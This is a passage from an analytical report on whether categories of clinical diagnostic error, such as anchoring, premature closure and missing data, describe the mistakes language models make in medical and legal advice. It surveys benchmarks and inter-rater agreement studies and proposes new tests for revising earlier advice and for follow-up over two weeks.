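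Unlike Ruth, Omar also faces an opponent. If he stops paying rent, his landlord may use the arrears against him or deny that he ever reported the broken boiler. Omar therefore needs proof, such as dated messages, whereas a doctor rarely needs proof that Ruth had an operation. *PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring answers in simulated legal consultations and found that models often failed to ask how the client could corroborate key facts. DEER has no entry for a fact that the adviser knows but the client can't prove.

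Medicine also has better records of its mistakes. Schiff and colleagues could sort hundreds of reported diagnostic errors, but no comparable collection of coded errors seems to exist for legal or financial advice. Guha, Zhang and colleagues write in *There is no free benchmark* that little is known about how widely marketed legal AI tools perform. Stanford HAI suggests targeted testing in areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to turn to general chatbots.

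Court judgments are a poor substitute for an archive of errors. The judgments in LexPilot, for instance, had to identify the main points in dispute, so they are unlikely to include a tenant who missed a deadline and moved out without contesting the eviction. DLawBench takes its US cases from federal courts, which hear few evictions.

Missing data and premature closure have been measured fairly well in law, but the evidence on anchoring is weaker. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested for framing effects, and half of the decisions it used concerned finance or legal and consumer rights. Under-triage, search satisficing, diagnostic momentum, safety netting and loss of follow-up appear not to have been measured outside medicine.

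No one has measured omitted deadlines either. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose giving no credit for the choice of response when an answer states an unsupported deadline as settled law, but they have tested their scoring only on 18 answers they wrote themselves. Their rule would also miss the failure most dangerous to Omar, an answer that never mentions a deadline, because it applies only when an answer states one.

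## How well the clinical categories fit language models

A category of error is useful only if different people would assign it to the same cases. Even experts often disagree about which cases fit the labels for doctors' biases.

### Whether reviewers agree

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight written accounts of a doctor working through a case and asked them to pick out the biases from a list. The physicians came from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew the labels better than most doctors, but they did not agree on whether any particular bias was present (kappas from 0.000 to 0.044).

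Kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement. If two physicians each ticked "anchoring" for a random quarter of the cases, they would both tick it in 1 case out of 16 and both leave it blank in 9 out of 16, so they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance. At the same tick rates, a kappa of 0.044 corresponds to agreement in only about 64% of cases.

The physicians also reported more biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis (3.45 on average) than when it implied a correct one (1.75), although the reasoning was the same. A letter responding to the editorial *Premature closure?* (2016) criticises the underlying "hypothesis of special cause", the assumption that a bad outcome must come from a different kind of thinking than a good one.

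Studies of language models are prone to the same mistake, because researchers often collect wrong answers first and then ask a person or another model to explain them. It would be safer to mix in right answers and hide which are which.

Reviewers agree more about where diagnosis fails. Schiff and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.58 for the step at fault, which means their two reviewers agreed on roughly 71% of cases. They would have agreed on about 32% if both had assigned steps at random in the proportions the survey found.

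The two studies are not directly comparable. Zwaan and colleagues chose ambiguous cases and asked 37 people to judge them separately, while Schiff's two reviewers ran the study together and had the reporting doctors' accounts of what went wrong. But we should expect some difference, because a medical record shows which tests a doctor ordered but not what the doctor was thinking.

In 31% of Schiff's cases a second failure contributed, so some of the disagreement was probably about which of two real failures mattered more. The same problem arises with model transcripts. Two readers should nearly always agree on whether a model asked Ruth about recent surgery, but they may well disagree on whether the missing question or the hasty conclusion did more to cause the bad advice.

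### Lack of knowledge or bias

Many position papers and guidelines treat biases as one of the primary causes of medical error, according to *Clarifying the muddle*. Some of the evidence comes from *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, in which Croskerry and Campbell (2021) reviewed 30 misdiagnoses from two emergency departments, each with the physician involved. They identified 168 instances of bias, or five to six per case. Anchoring was the most common, with 16. They found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases. In one, a junior doctor apparently did not know that a normal chest X-ray doesn't rule out a pulmonary embolism.

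Other researchers think such studies underestimate the role of knowledge, partly because biases are hard to identify afterwards, as *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* explains. They also argue that if most errors came from hasty thinking, doctors who slowed down should make fewer of them, yet several experiments found that telling doctors to be careful and thorough did not improve their accuracy. Experienced doctors usually make fewer errors than trainees, and greater knowledge explains this more easily than freedom from bias.

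Croskerry and Campbell reply that tidy written cases leave out the interruptions and pressure of a real emergency department, so experiments may miss biases that matter there. This objection is fair, but all 30 of their own cases had gone wrong and the reviewers knew it. Zwaan's physicians reported twice as many biases when they knew a case had gone wrong. Croskerry and Campbell also included no successful diagnoses for comparison, and they accept that the biases are only "probable". Experiments can induce some biases in doctors, but nobody has a good estimate of how many real errors biases cause.

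Both explanations can also be true of the same error. A doctor who knows exactly how a clot differs from asthma is probably harder to mislead with a remark about asthma.

This dispute should be easier to settle for language models than for doctors. If a model overlooks Ruth's operation, a tester can open a new conversation and ask whether knee surgery raises the risk of a clot. A wrong answer points to a gap in knowledge, while a right one suggests that the model had the knowledge but did not apply it to Ruth. The test works poorly on a doctor because the question reveals what he or she missed.

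How well the category of faulty knowledge fits probably depends on the model and the subject. Raters blamed a lack of knowledge for almost none of the errors that GPT-4o and two Claude models made on difficult diagnoses. On local rules, however, even recent models seem to lack knowledge. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy in July 2026. Of the 153 wrong answers that the researchers could classify, about 66% gave an outdated Australian rule and another 22% gave a rule from a different country. A doctor who had stopped reading guidelines or trained abroad could make the same mistakes, so the category fits these errors well.

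### Bias labels in reasoning traces

In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) tried to build a set of error labels from a model's reasoning traces. They asked GPT-4, already an old model, to reason step by step about cancer patients' notes. Two annotators read 150 responses, marked the first step that went wrong in each, and sorted the errors into types until no new ones appeared. The nine types included anchoring, confirmation bias, premature closure and factual error.

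The team then applied the labels to 600 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer and 822 about prostate cancer. GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its responses. The two annotators agreed closely (kappas from 0.85 to 0.89), which seems to contradict Zwaan and colleagues' findings.

The difference probably comes from the written definitions. Under Kenaston's rules, a step counts as anchoring if it went wrong by emphasising a single piece of information, whether or not that information came early. Confirmation bias under these rules means leaving out a check on whether the information suits the answer, whereas in psychology it means favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. Annotators can look for these features in a text without any theory of what caused them. Their agreement shows that they used the rules in the same way, but not that GPT-4 had the biases.

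The labels may still be useful as warnings, because anchoring, confirmation bias and serious omissions were especially common among the recommendations that clinicians rated as potentially harmful.

Kenaston and colleagues also asked three language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to apply the labels. These graders accepted 87% to 95% of the responses where the annotators had found no error. They matched the annotators' label in only 25% to 35% of the 120 responses with an error. When the researchers asked about each type of error separately, Claude's agreement rose to 44%, while the other two reached 28% and 29%. Some of these mismatches were errors that the graders missed. Kenaston and colleagues conclude that the graders could detect errors reasonably well but could not reliably tell one type from another.

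The bias labels in OncoRounds, the blood-cancer test, call for caution because a model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned all of them. It found errors in only 89 of the 1,008 traces (8.8%), which came from 17 models, including itself. Diagnostic failures were far more common. Across all 32 models and all three rounds, 11.7% of diagnoses were completely wrong and another 43.3% were only partly right.

The labelling rules explain some of this gap. Braitsch and colleagues excluded wrong diagnoses, incomplete workups and missed findings from the labels because other parts of the test already covered them. They also told the grader to judge each step by the information the model had at the time. This guards against hindsight bias, but a model that never requests the decisive test can still receive no error labels.

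The labels are also a poor guide to which models are accurate. The grader found errors in 3.3% of the traces from GLM 4.7, which ranked 25th of the 32 models in accuracy, and in 10.7% of those from MiniMax M2.5, which ranked fifth. Braitsch and colleagues checked a sample of 50 entries but report no measure of agreement for the bias labels.

The paper also seems to classify the same errors in two ways. Its methods section lists search satisficing and premature closure as cognitive biases. Its results section lists these two first among the most common errors but calls anchoring the most frequent cognitive bias, which makes sense only if the other two are not biases. With this inconsistency and only 93 labels in total, the paper gives weak support for its conclusion that models share the biases of novice doctors.

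Another way to test the fit is to sort errors without using clinical terms and see whether the clinical categories reappear. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a model describe and group about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of tasks, some of them medical. The second most common of the 17 resulting categories was leaving out something the task required, which is close to an error of omission. Another category, "incomplete reasoning", overlaps a little with premature closure, but none of the categories resembles anchoring.

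The list also has no category for failing to ask a question, although the interview tests show that models often do this. Most of the tasks probably supplied all the necessary facts, so this failure could not occur. Anchoring may also be missing because of the choice of tasks.

### What "anchoring" can mean in a model

If a chatbot says "asthma" at the start of a conversation and still says it at the end, we can call this "anchoring" because it resembles what an anchored doctor does. To find out whether anchoring also causes the chatbot's answer, a tester has to change the conversation and see how the answer responds.

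Suppose a tester sends the model all the facts of Ruth's case 100 times in each of four versions. With no earlier diagnosis in the conversation, the model ranks asthma first 40 times. With its own earlier reply, "this is most likely asthma", it does so 70 times. With the same words from a friend of Ruth's, the figure is 68. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it is 41. (These numbers are invented.)

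The results would show that the earlier diagnosis, not the extra text alone, raised the count by about 30. The increase would be unwarranted, because the model's first reply contained no facts about Ruth that the tester hadn't supplied. Since the friend's words had nearly the same effect, the effect would not be specific to the model's own answer. A tester can't run this experiment on one doctor, because the doctor would remember the earlier versions.

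The experiment would not show whether the model had copied the earlier diagnosis, deferred to it or discounted the facts against it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) makes a similar point about doctors. In the original psychological sense, even an irrelevant cue can cause anchoring, such as telling a doctor "you are the 47th patient today". A suggested diagnosis can also start a one-sided search for supporting evidence, so a doctor who keeps to it might be showing anchoring, confirmation bias or both.

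Martínez and Martínez recommend trying neutral cues, recording what the doctor suspected before the cue, and noting which tests the doctor orders afterwards. Someone with confirmation bias will tend to choose tests that could support the diagnosis and neglect those that could rule it out. OncoRounds recorded every request its models made, so researchers could look for this pattern, but Braitsch and colleagues counted the requests without sorting them this way.

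Some evidence suggests that the biases of language models only partly resemble human ones. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answers than to advice that agreed with them, which is the opposite of what confirmation bias would produce.

It therefore seems reasonable to call the effect of an earlier answer or a supplied opinion "anchoring" if the tester has measured it by comparing the model's advice with and without that answer or opinion. A tester who finds this effect can predict that hiding the earlier answer will change the advice, but can't assume that the model will respond to everything that helps an anchored doctor. Where nobody has made the comparison, as with the persistent diagnoses in OncoRounds, it is more accurate to say that the diagnosis did not change.

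The framing effect has less of this problem because its definition already describes the experiment that tests for it and doesn't depend on how the wording produces the effect.

### Failures without a good clinical category

Models sometimes fabricate facts. In *AusClinBench*, about 18 of the wrong answers that the researchers could classify (12%) gave a value they could not find in any rule. A doctor can misremember a dose, but DEER has no entry for an adviser who invents a precise rule. The nearest clinical category is faulty knowledge, which fits badly because a model can fabricate an answer where a doctor would know to look it up.

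Fabrication accounted for a small share of the failures in this test, and Braitsch and colleagues also found it rare in the traces from OncoRounds. It may be more common when a model has to recall facts than when the test supplies them.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each in separate conversations. Each answer added six or seven medical concepts on average, such as possible diagnoses and tests. Two answers to the same question shared about five of them.

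Differences between a model's answers to the same question are often harmless, since two good answers can mention different things. But some answers contradict each other. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tested advice on computer security and found that Claude 4.7 answered 92.2% of prompts consistently over ten runs. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, the model said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality, so a tester who read only one would have noticed nothing wrong.

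Rewording a question may change a model's answer more than repeating it does. In *AusClinBench*, two identical runs of one model agreed on 97.2% of answers. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, consistency ranged from 67% to 93% across ten models, though this test used only 15 questions.

The measured rate of missing data could depend on which product the tester used. GPT-5.3's answers included a request for more information 54% of the time through the developer interface, 76% in ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT Health. For GPT-5.4 the difference was reversed, with 77% through the developer interface and 52% in ChatGPT. Pu and colleagues matched the settings as closely as they could, but the companies' hidden instructions may differ.

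Doctors, like language models, are inconsistent, but a DEER code describes one case, so it can't record that the same adviser would have given different advice an hour later. The triage tests also showed that the required answer format can change the advice, which no clinical category covers.

A model can also give a sound explanation and then contrary advice. ChatGPT Health, for example, identified ketoacidosis but did not send the patient to hospital. This would count in DEER as a failure to recognise urgency, which in a doctor suggests poor judgement of the danger, but in a model the explanation and the advice may not depend on each other much.

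OncoRounds offers weaker evidence of this separation. The traces averaged 8.2 out of 10 for clinical reasoning, and 91.1% reached a threshold for high quality, but mean accuracy across all models was only 56.3%. Some of those traces may have reasoned well from too few facts, which is a different problem. Kenaston and colleagues warn that models also sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

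One error can reach many people. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small and now old model, on 200 medical exam questions, each asked in five styles. Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 of the questions. Someone who rephrased one of these questions to check the answer could have mistaken the repetition for confirmation.

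Suppose 10,000 patients have ten different illnesses, with 1,000 patients for each. If doctors make independent errors in 10% of cases, they will misdiagnose about 1,000 patients, spread over all ten illnesses, and a second doctor would catch about 900 of those errors. A model that always gets one illness wrong and the other nine right will also misdiagnose 1,000 patients, but asking it again will catch none of the errors. Its developer, though, has only one fault to find and correct.

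When a language model repeats the same mistake across many conversations, the closest clinical counterpart is a system error, such as a wrong guideline or a badly calibrated laboratory machine. Doctors who learned from the same textbook can also share a mistake, but they seldom repeat it as consistently.

### Causes that only people have

Some causes of human error have no real counterpart in a model. Croskerry and Campbell noted 28 instances of working conditions that may have contributed to the misdiagnoses. Seven were fatigue and four were lack of sleep, and they suspect that staff under-report both because they are so routine in emergency departments. Answering other people all night doesn't make a model's answer to Ruth worse. Its performance can decline as a conversation gets longer, but she can start a new one, while a tired doctor can't recover that quickly.

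Models may also be free of one common form of availability bias, in which a recent memorable case makes a diagnosis come to mind too easily. A model has no access to the previous patient's case unless the software carries information between conversations. A disease that appears unusually often in the training data might have a similar effect, but testers would have to check for that separately.

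### Which categories fit

In the table below, a category fits if models fail in the way it describes and a reader can recognise the failure from the advice or the conversation. It fits in part if its label implies an unproven cause or if it covers only some of what goes wrong.

| Clinical category | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Fits | The transcript shows what the model asked, although DEER needs an entry for asking the wrong questions |
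| Giving a known fact too little weight | Fits | The fact is in the conversation, and a tester can remove it to see whether the advice changes |
| Faulty knowledge | Fits in part | It covers outdated and foreign rules but not fabricated ones |
| Anchoring | Fits in part | Earlier answers and supplied opinions do affect advice, but an unchanged diagnosis doesn't show that they did |
| Framing effect | Fits | Its definition is an experiment that testers can run on a model |
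| Premature closure | Fits in part | Models often answer before the evidence is sufficient, but testers also apply the label to obedience and to forced choices |
| Search satisficing | Fits in part | There are clear examples, but reviewers can't reliably separate it from premature closure |
| Under-triage | Fits | It compares the advice with the patient's need, whatever the cause |
| Errors of omission and commission | Fits | Reviewers can compare the advice with a list of appropriate and harmful actions |
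| Automation bias | Fits | It describes the person taking the advice, not the model |
| Diagnostic momentum | Fits in part | Doubtful labels persist in model-written summaries, but there is little evidence that they become more certain |
| Failed follow-up | Fits in part | The model can tell the person what to watch for, but it usually can't check on them |
| Errors in physical examination and laboratory work | Does not fit | A chatbot does neither |
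| Fatigue and lack of sleep | Does not fit | A model does not tire from one conversation to the next |

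## Which categories current evaluations miss

A multiple-choice exam can't detect missing data, because a question about Ruth would mention her knee operation.

Exams test whether a model knows medical facts and can weigh evidence that somebody else has selected. Handler and colleagues deleted the right option, which also tests whether the model will decline to answer. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, most of them now old, and found average scores of about 78% on MedQA and 24% on the harder MedXpertQA. Some models changed their answers when the options were reordered. A harder exam leaves more room for improvement, but it still gives the model evidence that somebody else has selected.

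*InclusionMed* (2026) collected 388 tests of medical AI, of which only 79 involved several rounds of interaction. After an audit and trial runs, it kept four public tests and added a private one. None of these five mainly tests advice to patients and the public.

### HealthBench and the single reply

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages. OpenAI produced them both automatically and by having people try to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation ends with a user message, as TechRound explains, and the model under test writes only the next reply.

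Doctors wrote 48,562 marking criteria, nearly ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose Ruth's conversation had three positive criteria: sending her to hospital now (10), asking about recent surgery (5) and explaining how to use her inhaler (3). Recommending bed rest would lose 8 points. A reply that meets the surgery and inhaler criteria but doesn't send her to hospital scores 8 out of 18, or 44%. If it also recommends bed rest, it scores zero.

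GPT-4.1 marks the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors' marks agreed with one another.

HealthBench can detect omissions, harmful advice and under-triage, because doctors can write a criterion for each. It is weaker on missing data, because the test ends after the model's reply. A reply gets its 5 points for asking Ruth about surgery, but the test doesn't show whether the model would have used her answer. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) turns part of HealthBench into a separate test of follow-up questions and labels how important each question is to the diagnosis.

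The InclusionMed team dropped HealthBench because the eight models in their trial runs scored nearly the same on it. HealthBench is therefore a poor way to rank current models, but they may still make the errors it measures.

HealthBench Professional is a harder version based on clinicians' uses of ChatGPT. It has 525 cases, including the 191 adversarial queries that Handler and colleagues used. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench Professional*, chose the 525 from a pool of 15,079. Cases that were difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the test as in the pool. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI was testing its own products on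 its own test, but choosing cases that were difficult for its models should have lowered their scores, so that choice can't explain why they beat the doctors.

The InclusionMed team ran the same test on 22 models, most of them newer, and labelled the cases by task. The ten models with the best overall results, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a median score of 69.1 for communicating with patients and 55.5 for clinical decisions. All ten scored lower on planning treatment than on assessment and diagnosis. The treatment cases may have been harder or had stricter criteria, but a single total would have hidden the difference. The difference also resembles the pattern in ChatGPT Health's answers, where the diagnosis was right and the advice was wrong.

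### Twenty-one models and 29 staged cases

A staged case presents the facts in a fixed order, with questions along the way. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) used 29 such cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to test 21 models. These ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all now superseded.

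The questions covered five tasks: differential diagnosis (listing the diseases worth considering), choosing tests, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. Many questions had several correct options, and the model had to identify all of them. Each model worked through every vignette three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

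Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*. Yet the failure rate for differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. (Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, reports that it did so in all the models, but the paper itself has only "often".)

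The failure rate is the share of questions that a model did not answer completely correctly, so one missing or extra disease makes the whole answer a failure. Suppose a question lists ten diseases, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so its failure rate will be about 80%. With three diseases on the list, the same model would fail about 39% of the time.

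Using a statistical model of accuracy, Rao and colleagues found that the AI models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. This gap is substantial, but much smaller than the contrast between an 80% failure rate and a 90% success rate suggests.

Results look very different under a more lenient rule that doesn't penalize extra diseases. epocrates reports on a study in *Science* that used such a rule, in which OpenAI's o1, an older model, included the right diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases. The cases were also different, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Neither rule is ideal for Ruth, because the strict one treats leaving out a clot as no worse than adding a harmless cold, and the lenient one rewards a long list.

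Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rate can't show this, because a model also fails if it lists too many diseases. Counting missing and extra diseases separately would show which error was more common.

The high score for final diagnosis is also less reassuring than it looks, because a staged case supplies the next facts whatever the model has answered. Unlike Ruth's chatbot, a model that left a blood clot off its list and didn't choose the scan would still receive the scan result and could then name the clot.

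Rao and colleagues also introduced the PrIME-LLM score, which is meant to reward balanced performance. They plot a model's accuracy on each of the five tasks along one of five evenly spaced spokes and join the points. The score is the area of the resulting shape divided by the area for a perfect model, which equals (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5 if the accuracies are a, b, c, d and e in order around the plot.

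Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* explains that one weak task lowers the PrIME-LLM score more than it would lower an average. Under the score's formula, the difference is small. A model with 94% on four tasks and 50% on the other averages 85.2% and scores 0.72, while a model with 85.2% on all five scores 0.73. The score is roughly the square of the average, which spreads the models out (from 0.64 to 0.78) but hardly changes their order; its rank correlation with plain accuracy was 0.98. When two tasks are weak, the score also depends on whether they are next to each other on the plot.

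Models that developers had optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76, and the others averaged 0.67. The reasoning models were also generally newer, and Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, so the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning itself helps. No doctors took the test. The five separate task scores seem more useful than the combined score because they show where a model does badly.

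### How far a new fact should shift a judgement

An adviser can reach the right diagnosis and still misjudge some of the evidence. Script concordance testing, which medical schools have used for decades, measures those judgments. Test-takers read a case and a possible diagnosis, then learn one new fact and rate how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. If the diagnosis is a clot in Ruth's lung, a swollen calf should probably score +2 and a normal thyroid test 0.

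*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes scoring someone's judgements by how closely they match those of a panel of experts, rather than against a single answer key. In the usual method, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit and the others earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six doctors choose +2, three choose +1 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17. This allows for reasonable disagreement, but a model that avoids an error shared by the whole panel will lose marks.

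McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 of these questions in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the question sets but did not match senior residents or fully qualified doctors. As a rough comparison, students averaged 52, residents 71 and specialists 77 on a different set of questions in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009).

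The models also failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing, and they chose the ends of the scale too often, especially the models trained to reason. These errors are nearly the opposite of anchoring, and an exam that marks only the final diagnosis would miss both them and anchoring.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models, uses the same scale for 194 real emergency cases, in which the facts arrive in sequence. Two emergency physicians chose exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time, so nobody should expect a model to match them perfectly. But the physicians' final rankings of the possible diagnoses correlated at 0.77 with each other, while the eight models' rankings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.63 with the physicians' consensus. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without its reasoning mode.

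Accuracy declined as the evidence accumulated, and Mehandru and colleagues suggest that early errors carried forward. If early errors were the main problem, the models should have done better when they received all the evidence at once, but in the researchers' own comparison seven of the eight did worse. This casts some doubt on the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the two prompts also differed in other ways.

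### What each type of test covers

The table compares the seven DEER steps with the main types of test. "Measured" means the test would normally reveal a chatbot's errors at that step. "Partly" means it would reveal only some of them, such as misreading a fact but not failing to ask for it. Harm scoring refers to NOHARM, interactive cases to tests such as OncoRounds and Hx2Dx, and user trials to studies like the one by Bean and colleagues. The last row comes from the National Academies' definition of diagnostic error and is not a DEER step. The ratings are judgements, and an unusual test might deserve a different rating from others of its type.

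| Step | Exams | Scored replies | Staged cases | Harm scoring | Interactive cases | User trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and presentation | Unmeasured | Partly | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly |
| History | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Measured | Partly |
| Physical examination | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unmeasured |
| Tests | Partly | Partly | Measured | Measured | Measured | Unmeasured |
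| Assessment | Partly | Measured | Measured | Partly | Partly | Measured |
| Referral | Unmeasured | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unmeasured | Partly |
| Follow-up | Unmeasured | Partly | Unmeasured | Partly | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Explaining to the patient | Unmeasured | Partly | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly |

Interactive cases only partly test assessment because most score the diagnosis but not its urgency. User trials measure the assessment that the person and the model reach together, so they can't always show whether the person or the model made the error.

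Current evaluations best cover the steps in which a doctor gathers facts and thinks. No type of test fully measures what happens before a person asks for help or after the advice arrives.

### Follow-up and changed advice

Existing tests of follow-up mostly measure what a model writes about it. In the InclusionMed results, scores for the HealthBench Professional cases on follow-up and monitoring ranged from 29.0 for Kimi K3 to 85.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. These cases show whether a model can advise a clinician about follow-up, but they don't measure whether patients return.

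*InclusionMed* also includes CHI-Bench, in which a model works through administrative tasks at US healthcare organisations, using the same kinds of tools as the staff. A third of its 75 cases concern care management, which includes coordinating a patient's care. The best models completed only 25.3% of all the cases, under another all-or-nothing rule that requires a run to pass every check. Unlike Ruth's chatbot, a model in CHI-Bench has access to an organisation's records and procedures.

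*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) comes closer to her situation. It used 485 follow-up scenarios based on real cases to test a system for patients who have left hospital. It also found that ratings from general language models diverged from clinicians' preferences, which is a reason to be cautious about marking this kind of advice automatically. A test built from patients' questions still misses the patient who feels worse and doesn't write.

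Other tests check whether a model stays consistent, but only over minutes. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 conversations in which a person announces a plan to treat themselves and then sends more messages. They tested eight models on all of them to see whether advice that began safe became unsafe by the third message. They conclude that a safe first answer is an incomplete guide to the rest of the conversation. Three messages in a row don't test what happens when Ruth returns on Thursday with a new symptom.

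Evaluations now measure whether a model revises its judgement after a test result. ER-Reason does this for diagnoses, and Zeng and Zhang did it for estimates of risk, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. Uninformative additions left the model's estimates unchanged, and stronger evidence moved them further in nearly every case.

Advice is harder to revise when the person may already have followed it, and these tests don't measure how well models do this. If Ruth's chatbot told her on Monday to rest at home and a scan on Wednesday finds a clot in her leg, the chatbot has to withdraw Monday's advice as well as give the new diagnosis. Otherwise, she may try to follow both the old advice and the new.

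### Gaps that are less certain

*InclusionMed* sorts tests by user, task and ability rather than by type of error, so its audit of 388 tests can't show whether any of them covers a particular failure. The main types of test miss several failures, but smaller tests for these may exist.

One category that current evaluations miss is failing to notice that the person's account is wrong. Simulated patients usually answer from a script that matches the case, as in Hx2Dx. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), which has 254 cases and a simulated patient, lists "error-testing scenarios" among its contents without giving their number. Legal evaluations are ahead here, because the clients in DLawBench believe things that the court did not accept. A medical version might have a patient insist that she takes no medicines, then mention her contraceptive pill two messages later.

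Test cases, including interactive ones, usually give the model physical findings, such as "the left calf is swollen". With a patient at home, the model would have to ask her to compare her calves, explain how, and allow for the chance that she gets it wrong. A tester could measure whether the model does all this by giving people photographs or trained actors to examine.

A referral can fail even when the advice was good. If Ruth writes back that the clinic has no appointment until next week, the model should send her somewhere else today. A test that ends when the model says "see a doctor" gives full credit before this problem arises. A test could instead include Ruth's message and score the model's reply.

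Existing evaluations partly measure the harm that results when someone misunderstands correct advice. Bean and colleagues compared the conditions mentioned in conversation with those that people finally named, but their scores don't show whether someone misread the advice, forgot it or disagreed with it. Asking people to repeat the advice in their own words, before they choose what to do, would help to distinguish these causes.

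### A test for withdrawing earlier advice

A test of whether an AI changes its advice in response to new information could use 100 cases in which a person asks about a symptom, receives advice, and returns two days later with a result. Doctors would decide in advance how urgent each case would be after each possible result.

The tester would vary the earlier advice and the new result independently. The advice would be "rest at home", "go to hospital now" or absent. The result would indicate greater danger, indicate less danger or have no bearing on it. For Ruth, these results could be a leg scan that finds a clot, a lung scan that finds none, and a normal thyroid test. This gives nine versions of each case, and the tester would run each several times to allow for random variation.

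The main score would be how often the new advice matches the doctors' level of urgency. Suppose that after the leg scan, a model sends Ruth to hospital 95% of the time when the conversation contains no earlier advice, but only 80% of the time when the earlier advice was "rest at home". The earlier advice has then caused 15 percentage points of under-triage. The thyroid result checks for the opposite fault, which is changing the advice whenever a new message arrives. A model with this fault could appear to respond well to the leg scan, but the thyroid result would show that it is unreliable.

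A separate score would record whether the reply clearly cancels any earlier advice that no longer applies. Two doctors could mark this from the text.

### A test for follow-up over two weeks

A test of follow-up should use human participants, because the simulated ones in Bean and colleagues' study poorly predicted what real people did. Each participant would read a short description of an illness, discuss it with a chatbot and keep the conversation. Each day for the next 14 days, they would receive a text message describing how they now feel and choose whether to wait, see a doctor or go to hospital.

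The cases would include illnesses that improve, that worsen suddenly and that worsen slowly. Doctors would decide on which day, if any, the person should seek help. Ruth's messages might describe slightly more breathlessness every morning, with a swollen calf on day three.

The tester would randomly give half of the participants the chatbot's full advice and the other half the same advice without its safety netting. The score would be how many days too late people sought help. The tester would also report the number of unnecessary visits, because full advice might reduce the average delay from three days to one but double the visits by people who were getting better.

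This test would be slower and more expensive than marking replies, and pretending to be ill for two weeks is not the same as being ill. People may ignore a text message more easily than chest pain, or they may treat the daily message as a reminder, which a real patient wouldn't get. Comparing the two groups would partly solve this problem, since both would receive the same messages.

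## Which clinical remedies carry over to AI advice

A hospital that worked out why Ruth's doctor missed the clot could teach its doctors about anchoring, give them a checklist, ask colleagues to review difficult cases, or ring patients a week after they go home. Each has a rough counterpart for a language model. But some of these remedies do little even for doctors, and others depend on knowing what happened to the patient, which a chatbot's developer usually doesn't know.

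### Getting a doctor to think again

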